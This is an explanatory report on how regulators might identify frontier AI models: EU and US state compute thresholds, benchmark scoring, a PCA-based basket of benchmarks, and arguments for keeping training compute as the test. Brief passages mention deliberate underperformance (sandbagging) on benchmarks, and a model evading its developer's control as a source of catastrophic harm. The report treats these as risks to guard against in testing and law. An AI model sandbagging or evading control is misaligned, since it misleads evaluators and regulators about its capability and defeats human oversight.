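# Benchmarks for identifying frontier AI models: reasoning, coding and long multistep tasks

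## What counts as a frontier model, and what a benchmark score is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that place extra duties on the companies behind such models, such as assessing the risk of large-scale harm and reporting serious incidents. Most AI models fall outside these laws, so each law needs a test to determine which models it covers. At present that test is mainly training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

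Compute is an input to a model, but lawmakers worry about what the finished model can do. Researchers measure that with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. If benchmark scores tracked capability well enough, a regulator could write a score into the law instead of, or alongside, a number of operations. How well that would work depends on the wording of the statutes and on how testers produce a score.

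### The definitions now in law

The EU's AI Act classes the most capable models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

This definition is relative. As the best models improve, the standard rises, so a model that qualified at release might not qualify two years later. It is also unclear what counts as "matching" the most advanced models. The definition could cover only the single best model and its equals, or any model in the leading group. To apply the definition using test scores, a regulator would have to pick a reference model (an existing model whose score serves as the threshold for others) and decide how far below that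 score another model may fall and still count.

Under *Article 51* of the Act, in the version consolidated on 27 July 2026, high-impact capabilities are assessed using technical tools and methodologies, "including indicators and benchmarks". The article names no benchmark and sets no passing score. Its only number is a threshold for training compute, and a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The provider, roughly the company that puts the model on the market under its own name, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider may argue in the same notification that its model does not match the most advanced ones.

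The EU uses training compute as a stand-in for capability. *Recital 111*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do and recommends supplementing the threshold with benchmarks. The European Commission can also add a model to the class by individual decision, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria for this, set out in Annex XIII of the Act, include benchmark results, the size or quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. The Commission can therefore designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if it performs like models above that threshold.

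American state laws define frontier models more bluntly. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same elements and threshold. Illinois' SB 315 also uses the 10^26 figure, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports. New York's governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois law takes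 effect on the same day, although Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of its duties begin only in 2028.

Under these state definitions, a general-purpose model is a frontier model if and only if it exceeds 10^26 operations, regardless of how well it performs. None of the three definitions mentions a benchmark. California deliberately excluded models below the compute threshold, and an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists this exclusion among the changes to the bill.

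The two thresholds differ by a factor of ten, so the EU presumes that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations ranks with the most advanced in the world, while California, New York and Illinois do not count it as a frontier model. The laws also define the total differently. The EU recital includes the generation of synthetic training data, meaning text or other content that one model produces to train another. New York's definition covers the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data. A developer that used a lot of computation to generate synthetic data could therefore arrive at two different totals for one model.

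### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark consists of a list of tasks, from a few dozen to many thousands, and a grader for each task that decides whether the model succeeded. The grader for a multiple-choice question is an answer key, while programming tasks usually have a set of automatic checks that run the model's code. Essays and other open-ended work need a human judge or a second AI model, and two judges may disagree.

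A harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test. It gives the model the task's instructions and whatever tools the tester allows (a calculator, a web browser, a command line), stores notes between steps, and stops the run when time or money runs out. A model alone can only produce text. It needs a harness to edit a file or check its own work, so a benchmark always measures the model and the harness together.

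The tester then has to choose how many attempts the model gets and how to combine them. Suppose there are $N$ tasks and $k$ attempts at each, and the model succeeds in $c_i$ of its attempts at task $i$. A common choice is the plain average:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{k}$$

When a model attempts each task several times, one scoring rule averages the results, and another counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The two rules can give very different scores. A model with an even chance of solving each task on each independent attempt scores about 50% under the first rule. Under the second, with four attempts per task, its expected score is 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94%. If a statute set a threshold of 80% on a benchmark without specifying the scoring rule, whether it covered this model would depend on which rule the tester used.

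A benchmark score also depends on chance. If the tasks are a random sample of the work they represent and the model tries each one once, the standard error of the score is $\sqrt{S(1-S)/N}$. For a score of 80% on 200 tasks, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points and a 95% interval runs from roughly 74% to 86%. Two models that differ by three points on such a test may therefore have the same ability. A low score should be compared with the score that random guessing would give, which is 25% when every question has four options.

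Adding tasks or attempts does not fix every problem with a benchmark. One that remains is saturation, which occurs when the best models score so close to the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates them. Suppose the three leading models score 97%, 98% and 98% on a mathematics test, and an older, clearly weaker model scores 96%. A few of the remaining errors will be mistakes in the answer key. No threshold on this test can identify the frontier models, although the same test may have done so well two years earlier.

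Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. For example, a coding benchmark may use real bugs from public software projects, where the programmers have also published their fixes. If a model's developer later gathers training data from the same websites, the model may see those fixes and reproduce them without being able to fix comparable new bugs. Its score then overstates its ability. Test makers can keep their tasks secret, but then outsiders cannot check them.

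A score can also understate a model's capability if elicitation, the tester's effort to get the model's best performance, is weak. If one tester tells a model to answer a physics problem immediately in a single word, and another lets the same model work through the problem at length and run calculations, the second will probably record a higher score. Capability in the legal sense presumably means what the model can do when someone tries properly, so a score obtained with little effort is only a lower bound on it. A company that would take on legal duties by scoring high has little reason to try hard.

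### Three kinds of task

Thousands of tasks could test a general-purpose model. The main candidates for identifying frontier models are tests of general reasoning, code generation, and autonomous multistep planning.

A general reasoning task is typically a hard question with a short answer that the grader can check. For example, a question in the style of a graduate science exam might describe three identical, non-interacting spin-1/2 particles in a one-dimensional box with impenetrable walls, with a total spin of 3/2. In units of the lowest single-particle energy, what is the least energy the system can have: 3, 6, 9 or 14? The answer is 14, because a total spin of 3/2 means the spins are aligned, so no two particles can share a level, and the energies of the three lowest levels (1, 4 and 9) add up to 14. Someone who forgets the exclusion rule will answer 3, and someone who puts two particles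 in the lowest level will answer 6. Good questions of this type have wrong options that match particular mistakes, and they can't be answered by looking up a single fact.

The sample task for code generation is to fix a bug in a calendar program. The model receives the program's source code and a user's complaint that the program counts one day too few whenever a period includes February 29. The model has to find the faulty function among many files and correct it. The grader then runs checks that failed before the repair and should now pass, along with checks that passed before and should still pass. The second group is included because a careless repair often breaks something else.

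An autonomous multistep task is longer, and the model gets no help along the way. For example, a model might be given access to a company's server and told to find out why a nightly sales report has been failing, fix the cause, regenerate the past month's reports, and check the totals against the accounts. The model has to make a plan, carry out perhaps a hundred actions, notice when something has gone wrong, and decide when it is finished. The grader looks mostly at the final state of the server.

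The length is what makes such tasks informative. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the whole, it will complete a task of 100 steps only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step the figure is about 90%. A difference in reliability that is almost invisible on short questions becomes large on long tasks. (Real models can sometimes go back and repair an error, so the arithmetic is only a rough guide, but the ability to recover is itself part of what the tests pick up.)

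This report uses reasoning, coding and long multistep tasks, rather than translation or chess, as signs of general capability. A good sign should improve when a model improves across the board, and should be difficult to raise by training for one narrow skill. Hard science questions require wide knowledge and chains of inference. Programming requires exact reasoning that a machine can easily check, and models also use code to do much else on a computer. Long tasks draw on both sets of skills and also require planning and persistence. The choice fits the EU texts reasonably well. Under Recital 111, benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk, and the recital's example criteria for designation include autonomy and access to tools. These arguments concern what the tests should show, and evidence is needed to establish whether scores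 in the three categories actually rise together and whether they separate the leading models from the rest.

### General capability and specific dangers

High scores in all three categories would show that a model is broadly capable, but not that it is dangerous in any particular way. New York's law defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people, or causes over a billion dollars in damage. The model must have materially contributed to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The particles in the box and the leap-year bug have no direct bearing on any of these. A model that does well on both might know little virology, and a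 specialized protein-design model that fails both could perhaps be of real use to a weapon maker.

The laws first use a general measure to identify which models to regulate, then require developers to check those models for particular dangers. In New York, a large developer whose model passes 10^26 operations must set its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and assess the model against them. The EU Act likewise requires providers of models already in the special class to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. The proposal to use benchmark scores in reasoning, coding and long tasks concerns the first step. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has published separate external studies on general measures and on tests for risk. Vanschoren (2025), *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, covers the tests for risk.

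### The positions in dispute

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) favor a basket of benchmarks. According to the abstract in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, their method starts with a diverse set of existing tests and applies principal components analysis, a statistical technique that finds the few dimensions along which scores vary most. This produces a compact measure of capability on which a regulator could set a threshold. The study does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

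Others would keep training compute as the legal test, largely because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. Still others consider both compute and general benchmarks too indirect. They would classify models by dangerous-capability evaluations, which test for an ability tied to a specific severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks.

The remaining position is to regulate the company instead of the model, and part of it is already law. The three states reserve their heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York's amendment replaced an earlier test based on compute with this revenue test. But the revenue test applies only to companies that train a model above the 10^26 threshold. A small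 company that does so is still a frontier developer with some duties, while a company whose models all stay below the threshold has none under these laws, however high its revenue. Regulating fully by company would require dropping the model threshold.

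## The case for classifying models by a basket of benchmarks

Developers already run new models on a familiar set of benchmarks and publish the results. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that a regulator combine such scores into one number and compare it with a reference model's. A model that reaches the reference would have high-impact capabilities in the AI Act's sense. They think this is potentially more robust than counting training operations. Two developers can use the same amount of computation and produce quite different models, for instance if one has better training data, and the scores reflect that difference.

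The proposal addresses one legal question, whether a model matches the most advanced ones. The researchers leave open whether their method suits the next step, classifying a model as one with systemic risk. Still, Recital 111, in the European Commission's online text, calls for a methodology for that classification, and the Joint Research Centre (2025) expects the collection containing the proposal to inform regulatory work under the Act.

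### Choosing the tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks that the field generally accepts. Simple signs of acceptance are more than 100 citations, or companies using the test to compare frontier models. Each benchmark should measure general capability or add a skill that the rest of the basket lacks. If providers are to test their own models, every task must be public. As a rule of thumb, running a benchmark on a comparable model should cost no more than $1,000, and one skilled person should need no more than three working days to set it up and run it. If a benchmark exceeds either limit, the regulator could prescribe a subset of its tasks. The researchers concede that indicators like citation counts are arbitrary and open to cherry-picking, so they would give the final say to the body that selects the benchmarks, perhaps with advice from a multidisciplinary expert group.

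The last criterion is that a benchmark must not be saturated. Under their rule, saturation begins when the three most capable models all score within one percentage point of the ceiling. This threshold is so strict that the saturated mathematics test from the earlier example, with its leaders at 97%, 98% and 98%, would stay in the basket. The regulator could get around this by lowering the ceiling to 98% to allow for mislabeled questions, and the same three scores would then count as saturated. In practice, the rule therefore depends on an estimate of how many questions are faulty.

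Their suggested basket has six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning with ten answer options per question.
- GPQA-diamond, a set of science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour each.
- MATH-level-5, the hardest of the five levels of a mathematics benchmark.
- HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.
- SWE-bench Verified, on which a model repairs bugs in real software projects. The researchers suggest 50 of its 500 tasks.
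- MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, in its reduced "lite" version.

The last two are agent benchmarks, in which the model works through many steps with tools. The researchers suspected in 2025 that HumanEval had stopped separating frontier models. But the three best HumanEval scores in their data are 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, so their saturation rule would not remove it unless the regulator lowered the ceiling.

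### How principal component analysis turns many scores into one

The simplest way to combine benchmarks is to average them, but someone has to decide how much each one counts. Hobbhahn and colleagues instead derive the weights from the scores with principal component analysis (PCA).

A chart can compare two benchmarks, with one on each axis and a point for each model. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the other, the points form a long, thin cloud running diagonally across the chart. PCA finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, called the first principal component. The second component is at right angles to the first and follows the largest remaining spread. With four benchmarks, the cloud has four dimensions and can't be drawn, but the calculation is the same. A model's position along the first component is a single number that preserves as much as possible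 of the differences between models.

The calculation starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Some benchmarks have wider spreads than others, or different units altogether, so the analyst first standardizes each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If $z_{mi}$ is the standardized score of model $m$ on benchmark $i$, the first component is the set of weights $w_i$ that maximizes

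$$\sum_m \Big(\sum_i w_i z_{mi}\Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i^2 = 1.$$

The share of total variance that the first component explains measures how much of the variation in benchmark scores the single number captures. For two standardized benchmarks with a positive correlation $r$, that share is $(1+r)/2$, so it is 90% when the correlation is 0.8 and falls to 50% when the benchmarks are uncorrelated. For four uncorrelated benchmarks it is 25%, so a share of 50% indicates some correlation among four benchmarks but none between two.

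Under the proposal, the regulator would keep such a table, covering models from weak to strong, and compute the weights once for each version of the basket. The means, standard deviations and weights then stay fixed, so a developer can score a new model without repeating the analysis. The threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator considers borderline. The researchers recommend revising the benchmarks, threshold and testing instructions every six months.

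### Where the method comes from

The idea of using the first component as a measure of capability comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). A scaling law is an empirical formula for how a model's errors fall as its developer uses more computation for training. Researchers usually establish one by training a single design at several sizes, which is expensive and gives a result that holds only for that family of models. Ruan and colleagues instead used models that others had already published, which is why they called their scaling laws "observational".

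They assumed that a few underlying capabilities account for performance on all tasks, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into those capabilities. For model $m$ in family $f$, with training compute $C_m$ and capabilities $S_m$, they wrote

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log(C_m) + \nu_f.$$

The two constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ are specific to each model family. A family with good data and training methods reaches a given capability with fewer operations, so a fixed number of operations corresponds to different capabilities in different families. This is the theoretical argument for using a benchmark threshold instead of a compute threshold.

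The evidence came from the scores of 77 base models (models without later training to follow instructions) in 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the top three explained about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpreted the first as general capability because it was roughly a weighted average of all the tests. The second emphasized mathematics and coding, and the third mostly programming. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

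They also tested the components' predictive power by fitting their formula on 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, and using it to forecast how 30 larger models would do on tasks such as unscrambling words. The forecasts were considerably more accurate than those based on training compute. This is good evidence that the components are informative about capability, at least for the models of 2023 and 2024.

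### The formula applied to real models

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried the method on 33 models, using only the four question-and-answer benchmarks from their basket. With each score written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is

$$\text{Score} = 2.60 \times \text{MMLU-Pro} + 3.27 \times \text{GPQA-diamond} + 2.30 \times \text{MATH-level-5} + 1.98 \times \text{HumanEval} - 5.25.$$

The four benchmarks have almost equal weights when scores are standardized, each between 23% and 26% of the total. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier mostly because the models' scores on it vary least, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points (calculated from the published weights), compared with more than 20 for each of the others.

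For illustration they took OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, while noting that a stronger one would have been more realistic by July 2025. Its four scores were 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, so the formula gives

$$1.911 + 1.436 + 1.095 + 1.786 - 5.25 \approx 0.98.$$

The published figure is 0.99, and the small difference comes from rounding the weights. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o itself, meet the threshold.

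Running every benchmark on every model would be wasteful, so the researchers add a three-step screen. The first step excludes models that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro. The second requires at least 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. Only models that pass both steps go on to the remaining benchmarks, including the expensive agent tests, and receive a combined score. The percentages are illustrative, as is the choice of GPT-4o.

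| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Combined score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 | Reference model |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.2% | 44.4% | 52.1% | 87.8% | 0.80 | Out at step 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.4% | 44.4% | 37.7% | 81.1% | 0.49 | Out at step 2 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 68.8% | 43.9% | 49.2% | 81.7% | 0.74 | Out at step 3 |
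| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 | Out at step 3 |

GPT-4o-mini misses the first cutoff by less than two points, although it beats GPT-4o on both GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passes the GPQA-diamond minimum and fails only in mathematics. The wording of the second step is not entirely clear on whether a model drops out if it misses one minimum or only if it misses both. If it must miss both, Claude 3 Opus fails at the third step instead, since its score of 0.49 is far below the cutoff. Amazon Nova Pro clears every individual minimum and fails only on the combined score.

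Across the full table, the screen works as intended. It removes 19 of the 33 models after a single cheap test and three more after the second step, if missing one minimum is enough to exclude a model. It removes none of the nine models that reach the threshold. A plain average of the four scores puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a similar simplified version, in which the regulator either uses the nearly equal weights from PCA or sets its own, and they expect it to lose very little accuracy. The average might well suit a statute or guideline better, because a judge could check it by hand.

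### How stable the ranking is

In this sample the first component explains 69% of the variance, the second 18% and the third 6%. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that this is less than Ruan and colleagues found. The comparison is even less favorable than it looks, because three components out of four always explain at least 75% of the variance, while three out of eight can explain as little as 37.5%. Still, the first component's 69% is far above the 25% it would explain if the four tests were unrelated, so the tests largely agree.

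To test how easily the ranking changes, the researchers altered the data in several ways and measured the effect with Kendall's tau. This statistic compares the order of each pair of models in two rankings, which for 33 models means 528 pairs. It is 1 if every pair keeps its order and 0 if as many pairs switch as stay the same.

- With random errors added to every score, tau was 0.97 for errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points and 0.91 for 5 points. For 10 points the document prints two values, 0.72 and 0.82, and only the second is arithmetically possible for 33 models without ties.
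- With one of the four benchmarks removed, tau stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. With two removed it fell to between 0.80 and 0.88.
- With 20 randomly chosen models left out, tau averaged 0.98 over 100 draws. It was still 0.81 when only three models remained.

A tau of 0.91 means that about 23 of the 528 pairs changed order. Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, but they also call the analysis preliminary and say that a real implementation would need far more rigor. Their data support this caution. In their table, Llama-2-7B scores 73.3% on the hardest mathematics questions, slightly ahead of OpenAI's much stronger o1-preview, which is very unlikely to be right. A failed test run also left DeepSeek-R1 near the bottom. Such entries affect the means, spreads and weights, so this particular formula is not fit to use as it stands.

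There is a bigger difficulty with the robustness tests. Most of the 528 pairs are easy, because they set a strong model against a weak one, and they keep their order under almost any disturbance. A legal threshold matters only for the few models close to it. Mistral Large is 0.05 below GPT-4o. An extra 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would close the gap, which is three or four of that test's 198 questions. Now suppose each of its four scores carries an independent error of 2.5 points, the smallest disturbance in the tests. With the published weights and a fixed threshold, the combined score then has a standard deviation of about 0.13, and Mistral Large would cross the line in roughly 35% of repeated measurements. The ranking as a whole would still look excellent, with a tau of 0.97. (Hobbhahn and colleagues consider even these errors large, and averaging several runs would reduce the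 random part.)

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), an unrelated study, had the same result. Two ways of constructing a capability scale ranked 14 models almost identically (rank correlation 0.97), but switching between them changed 30% of the verdicts that depended on the scale. One scale spread the four strongest models over 0.42 units and the other over 0.13. A regulator would therefore learn more from the share of models near the classification threshold that change class than from a rank correlation across all models.

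### Whether the first component measures capability

Even a stable ranking could measure the wrong thing. It would then lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users claim. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies and listed weak construct validity among the systemic flaws of benchmarking. They warn against disproportionate trust in benchmarks, and all three editors of the Joint Research Centre proposal co-wrote the paper.

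There is strong evidence that benchmarks share one main dimension, and it has held up with newer models. The research organization Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not much below the 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard of frontier models and found that the first component explained 79.4% of the variance for the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

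It is harder to establish what that dimension consists of. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects to using PCA for this purpose, partly because it does not account for errors specific to one benchmark. If a test has an odd answer format that trips up some models, the effect goes into the capability estimate. Factor analysis, the method psychologists use for intelligence and personality tests, gives each test its own error term. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, likewise argue that aggregate leaderboard scores contain substantial measurement noise that nobody has properly quantified.

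Kearns's second objection is that the first component is partly a proxy for model size. He used scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks from a public leaderboard with more than 4,000 models. In a typical run, the logarithm of a model's parameter count (the number of adjustable values in it) accounted for about 53% of the variation in the first component. He then built an alternative that treats size as a separate influence on capability. When tasks were left out of the fitting, the alternative predicted their scores better than PCA did for 12 of the 19, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47. The difference was not statistically significant, so his theoretical objection is stronger than his evidence that the alternative would give regulators better results.

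Kearns's finding matters for the choice between benchmarks and compute. If the first component measured only scale, a regulator could count operations and skip the tests. Only the part of the score that scale does not explain can justify the extra testing. That part is nearly half in his data, though some of it is noise and parameter count is not the same as training compute.

Zhu found a similar pattern with time. In his snapshot, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the dominant factor. This is partly to be expected, since newer models are better, but it means a formula can look impressive just by separating old models from new ones. Epoch AI notes that its own correlations are also higher when the data span several years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. The 33 models in the worked example run from the Llama 2 generation of 2023 to OpenAI's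 o3-mini of January 2025. Under the AI Act, a model is compared with the most advanced ones at the time, and the difficult cases will mostly be models released within a few months of each other, so a convincing test of the proposal would use only such models.

A single number also hides differences in profile. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied PCA to Epoch's benchmark collection and found one dominant dimension, plus a second that it named after Anthropic's Claude models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes models high on the second dimension as strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. In a weighted sum, strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. In the worked example, o3-mini ranks first and o1-preview second because o3-mini was 22 points ahead in mathematics, even though o1-preview did better on both MMLU-Pro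 and GPQA-diamond. PCA cannot determine whether that makes o3-mini the more advanced model, because the answer depends on what the regulator wants to know.

### The missing agent benchmarks

The proposed basket would include at least one agent benchmark, and probably several, but the worked example has none. All the published results, including the 69% figure and the tau values, therefore cover only short questions and short programs. Adding SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench would require a new analysis with new weights and a new threshold, and the first component might explain less of the variance.

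Some evidence suggests the omission does little harm. Ruan and colleagues predicted scores on two agent benchmarks from ordinary tests such as MMLU and HumanEval. They fitted their formula on all but the top 10% of models, then accurately forecast the scores of those they had left out. Programming scores were especially informative. However, the models left out were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other, and agent tasks in 2024 were much shorter and simpler than what developers now use models for.

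Zhu's more recent data cover twelve benchmarks, four of which test paid professional work or multistep tool use. He left out each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and a representation with three factors explained 81%. The advantage of three factors was statistically clear with the linear methods that fitted best, but it reversed with methods based on decision trees. The eleven predictors always included the other professional and agent benchmarks, so he did not test whether academic questions alone would be enough. On this evidence, a general index predicts most of the variation in agent performance. The remaining fifth or so could easily change how a model near the threshold is classified, which is a good reason to measure agent ability directly.

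### Public tests and hidden ones

Hobbhahn and colleagues want the tasks to be public so that providers can assess their own models, but this criterion works against the others. Public tasks are prone to contamination, which can inflate scores, and the formula includes any inflated score in the combined result. The basket also favors well-known and widely cited tests, whose tasks are the most likely to have spread across the web.

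They reply that the authority may keep hidden test sets and use them to check for overfitting (memorized answers in place of general skill) and deliberate underperformance. It could also run hidden benchmarks through an online interface, so that a provider's model answers the questions without the provider receiving the full set in advance. They would also forbid providers to train on the test questions to raise or lower their scores.

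Hidden tests would solve much of the contamination problem, but a provider could no longer work out its own classification from published materials, which was one of the attractions of the formula. The regulator would also need to write new tasks regularly, since each use exposes them to another company. A mixed arrangement seems more workable, with public benchmarks for self-assessment and a hidden set of matching difficulty for models near the threshold. If a model did much better on the public questions than on the hidden ones, the regulator would have reason to distrust its public score.

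## The case for keeping training compute as the legal test

Some researchers would keep training compute as the legal test mainly because developers know roughly how many operations a training run will take before it begins. Benchmarks cannot be run until there is a model to test. If developers have to report the expected compute in advance, a regulator can ask for precautions during training, such as protecting the unfinished model against theft.

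*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. It concedes that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but argues that compute is better than any other available metric for the narrow task of picking out models that deserve a closer look.

### Why compute is practical

Computation is easy to count. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^26 operations would keep roughly 10,000 such chips busy for a year, and a real run would need more because chips rarely work at full speed. Before training, a developer can estimate the total from the model's design and the amount of data. For a standard language model with $N$ parameters, trained on $D$ tokens (word fragments), a common approximation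 is

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens would take about 10^26 operations. This estimate may be off by tens of percent, but that rarely matters when the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year.

Outsiders can also check a model's training compute without learning the developer's secrets. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, even if it knows nothing about the model's architecture or training data. Checking a benchmark score requires access to the model and people who know how to test it.

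Compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a worse model, but deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, can lower a benchmark score without any loss of ability. Training cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimated, on optimistic assumptions, that renting chips for a 10^26 run cost about $70 million in 2024, so a high threshold spares universities and most startups.

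The outside check on compute figures is still mostly theoretical, however. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to verify them. When Epoch AI tried to list the models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, it searched for candidates partly by looking for benchmark scores that matched those of models known to exceed that threshold. Several developers had published too little for it to estimate compute directly. A regulator with the power to demand records would be better placed, but outsiders had to use benchmark scores as a substitute for compute figures.

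Proposals also differ on which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run, because later fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total and developers repeat it many times. They acknowledge that later work can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Their advice also predates reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which depend heavily on reinforcement learning after pre-training. For these reasons, the EU's broader count now looks safer.

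### A first filter

Under Heim and Koessler's proposal, a model above the compute threshold would trigger notification, testing and a risk assessment, and the results, rather than compute, would determine which safety measures the developer must take. They would match crude metrics with light duties and keep expensive or restrictive duties for better metrics. The developer could later drop any precautions that proved unnecessary. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats the threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny. EU law already uses simple filters of this kind elsewhere. Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess systemic risks, whatever their content.

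Dropping the compute threshold could be expensive. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the veto of California's SB 1047 in 2024, argues that a law without any such filter would require dangerous-capability tests on every new model. Large companies could afford these tests but many startups could not, and most of the tests would examine models that nobody expects to be dangerous. The argument is strong against testing every model but weaker against the benchmark proposal, because that proposal's cheap first step also removes most models.

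A later defense relies on the fact that compute can be estimated before training. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose in *Training Compute Thresholds* that providers notify the European Commission when they commit resources to pre-training, according to the abstract in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. A benchmark could not trigger a notice that early, because there would be no trained model to test. They also say that the rules need to clarify how certain a provider must be that its model will exceed the threshold.

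Missing a capable model is a more serious mistake for a filter than catching a harmless one, because later tests can clear the harmless model, but nobody runs them on a model the filter missed. The EU's procedures for contesting and designating models can correct both mistakes. The American state definitions have no equivalent, so they rely on the compute figure much more heavily than Heim and Koessler intended.

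### The same capability for less compute

The oldest objection to a compute test is that developers keep learning to get more capability from less compute. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) lists better data, better training after the initial run and new architectures as sources of capability that a count of operations misses. Cohere, itself a model developer, notes that Meta's Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters. Parameter count differs from training compute, though, and a small new model can beat a large old one even if each year's best models are still those trained with the most compute. Transformer maintains that this link between compute and the best models held for frontier language models up to 2024.

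Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* contrasts compute thresholds with US banking law, which regulates banks partly by size. Banks generally want to grow, whereas AI companies want to cut compute costs even without regulation, and a threshold gives them one more reason to do so.

How much this matters depends on the rate of improvement. Suppose a model needs 10^26 operations today to reach a certain capability, and the requirement falls by a factor of $g$ each year. After $t$ years, an equally capable model needs

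$$C(t) = \frac{10^{26}}{g^t}.$$

| Assumed fall per year | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 (a third of the threshold) | 1.1 × 10^25 (a ninth) |
| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10^25 (a tenth) | 1.0 × 10^24 (a hundredth) |

If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year, a model as capable as one trained at the American threshold will need well under that amount within a year, and less than the EU threshold after a little more than two years. If it falls tenfold each year, the compute needed will reach the EU threshold in one year.

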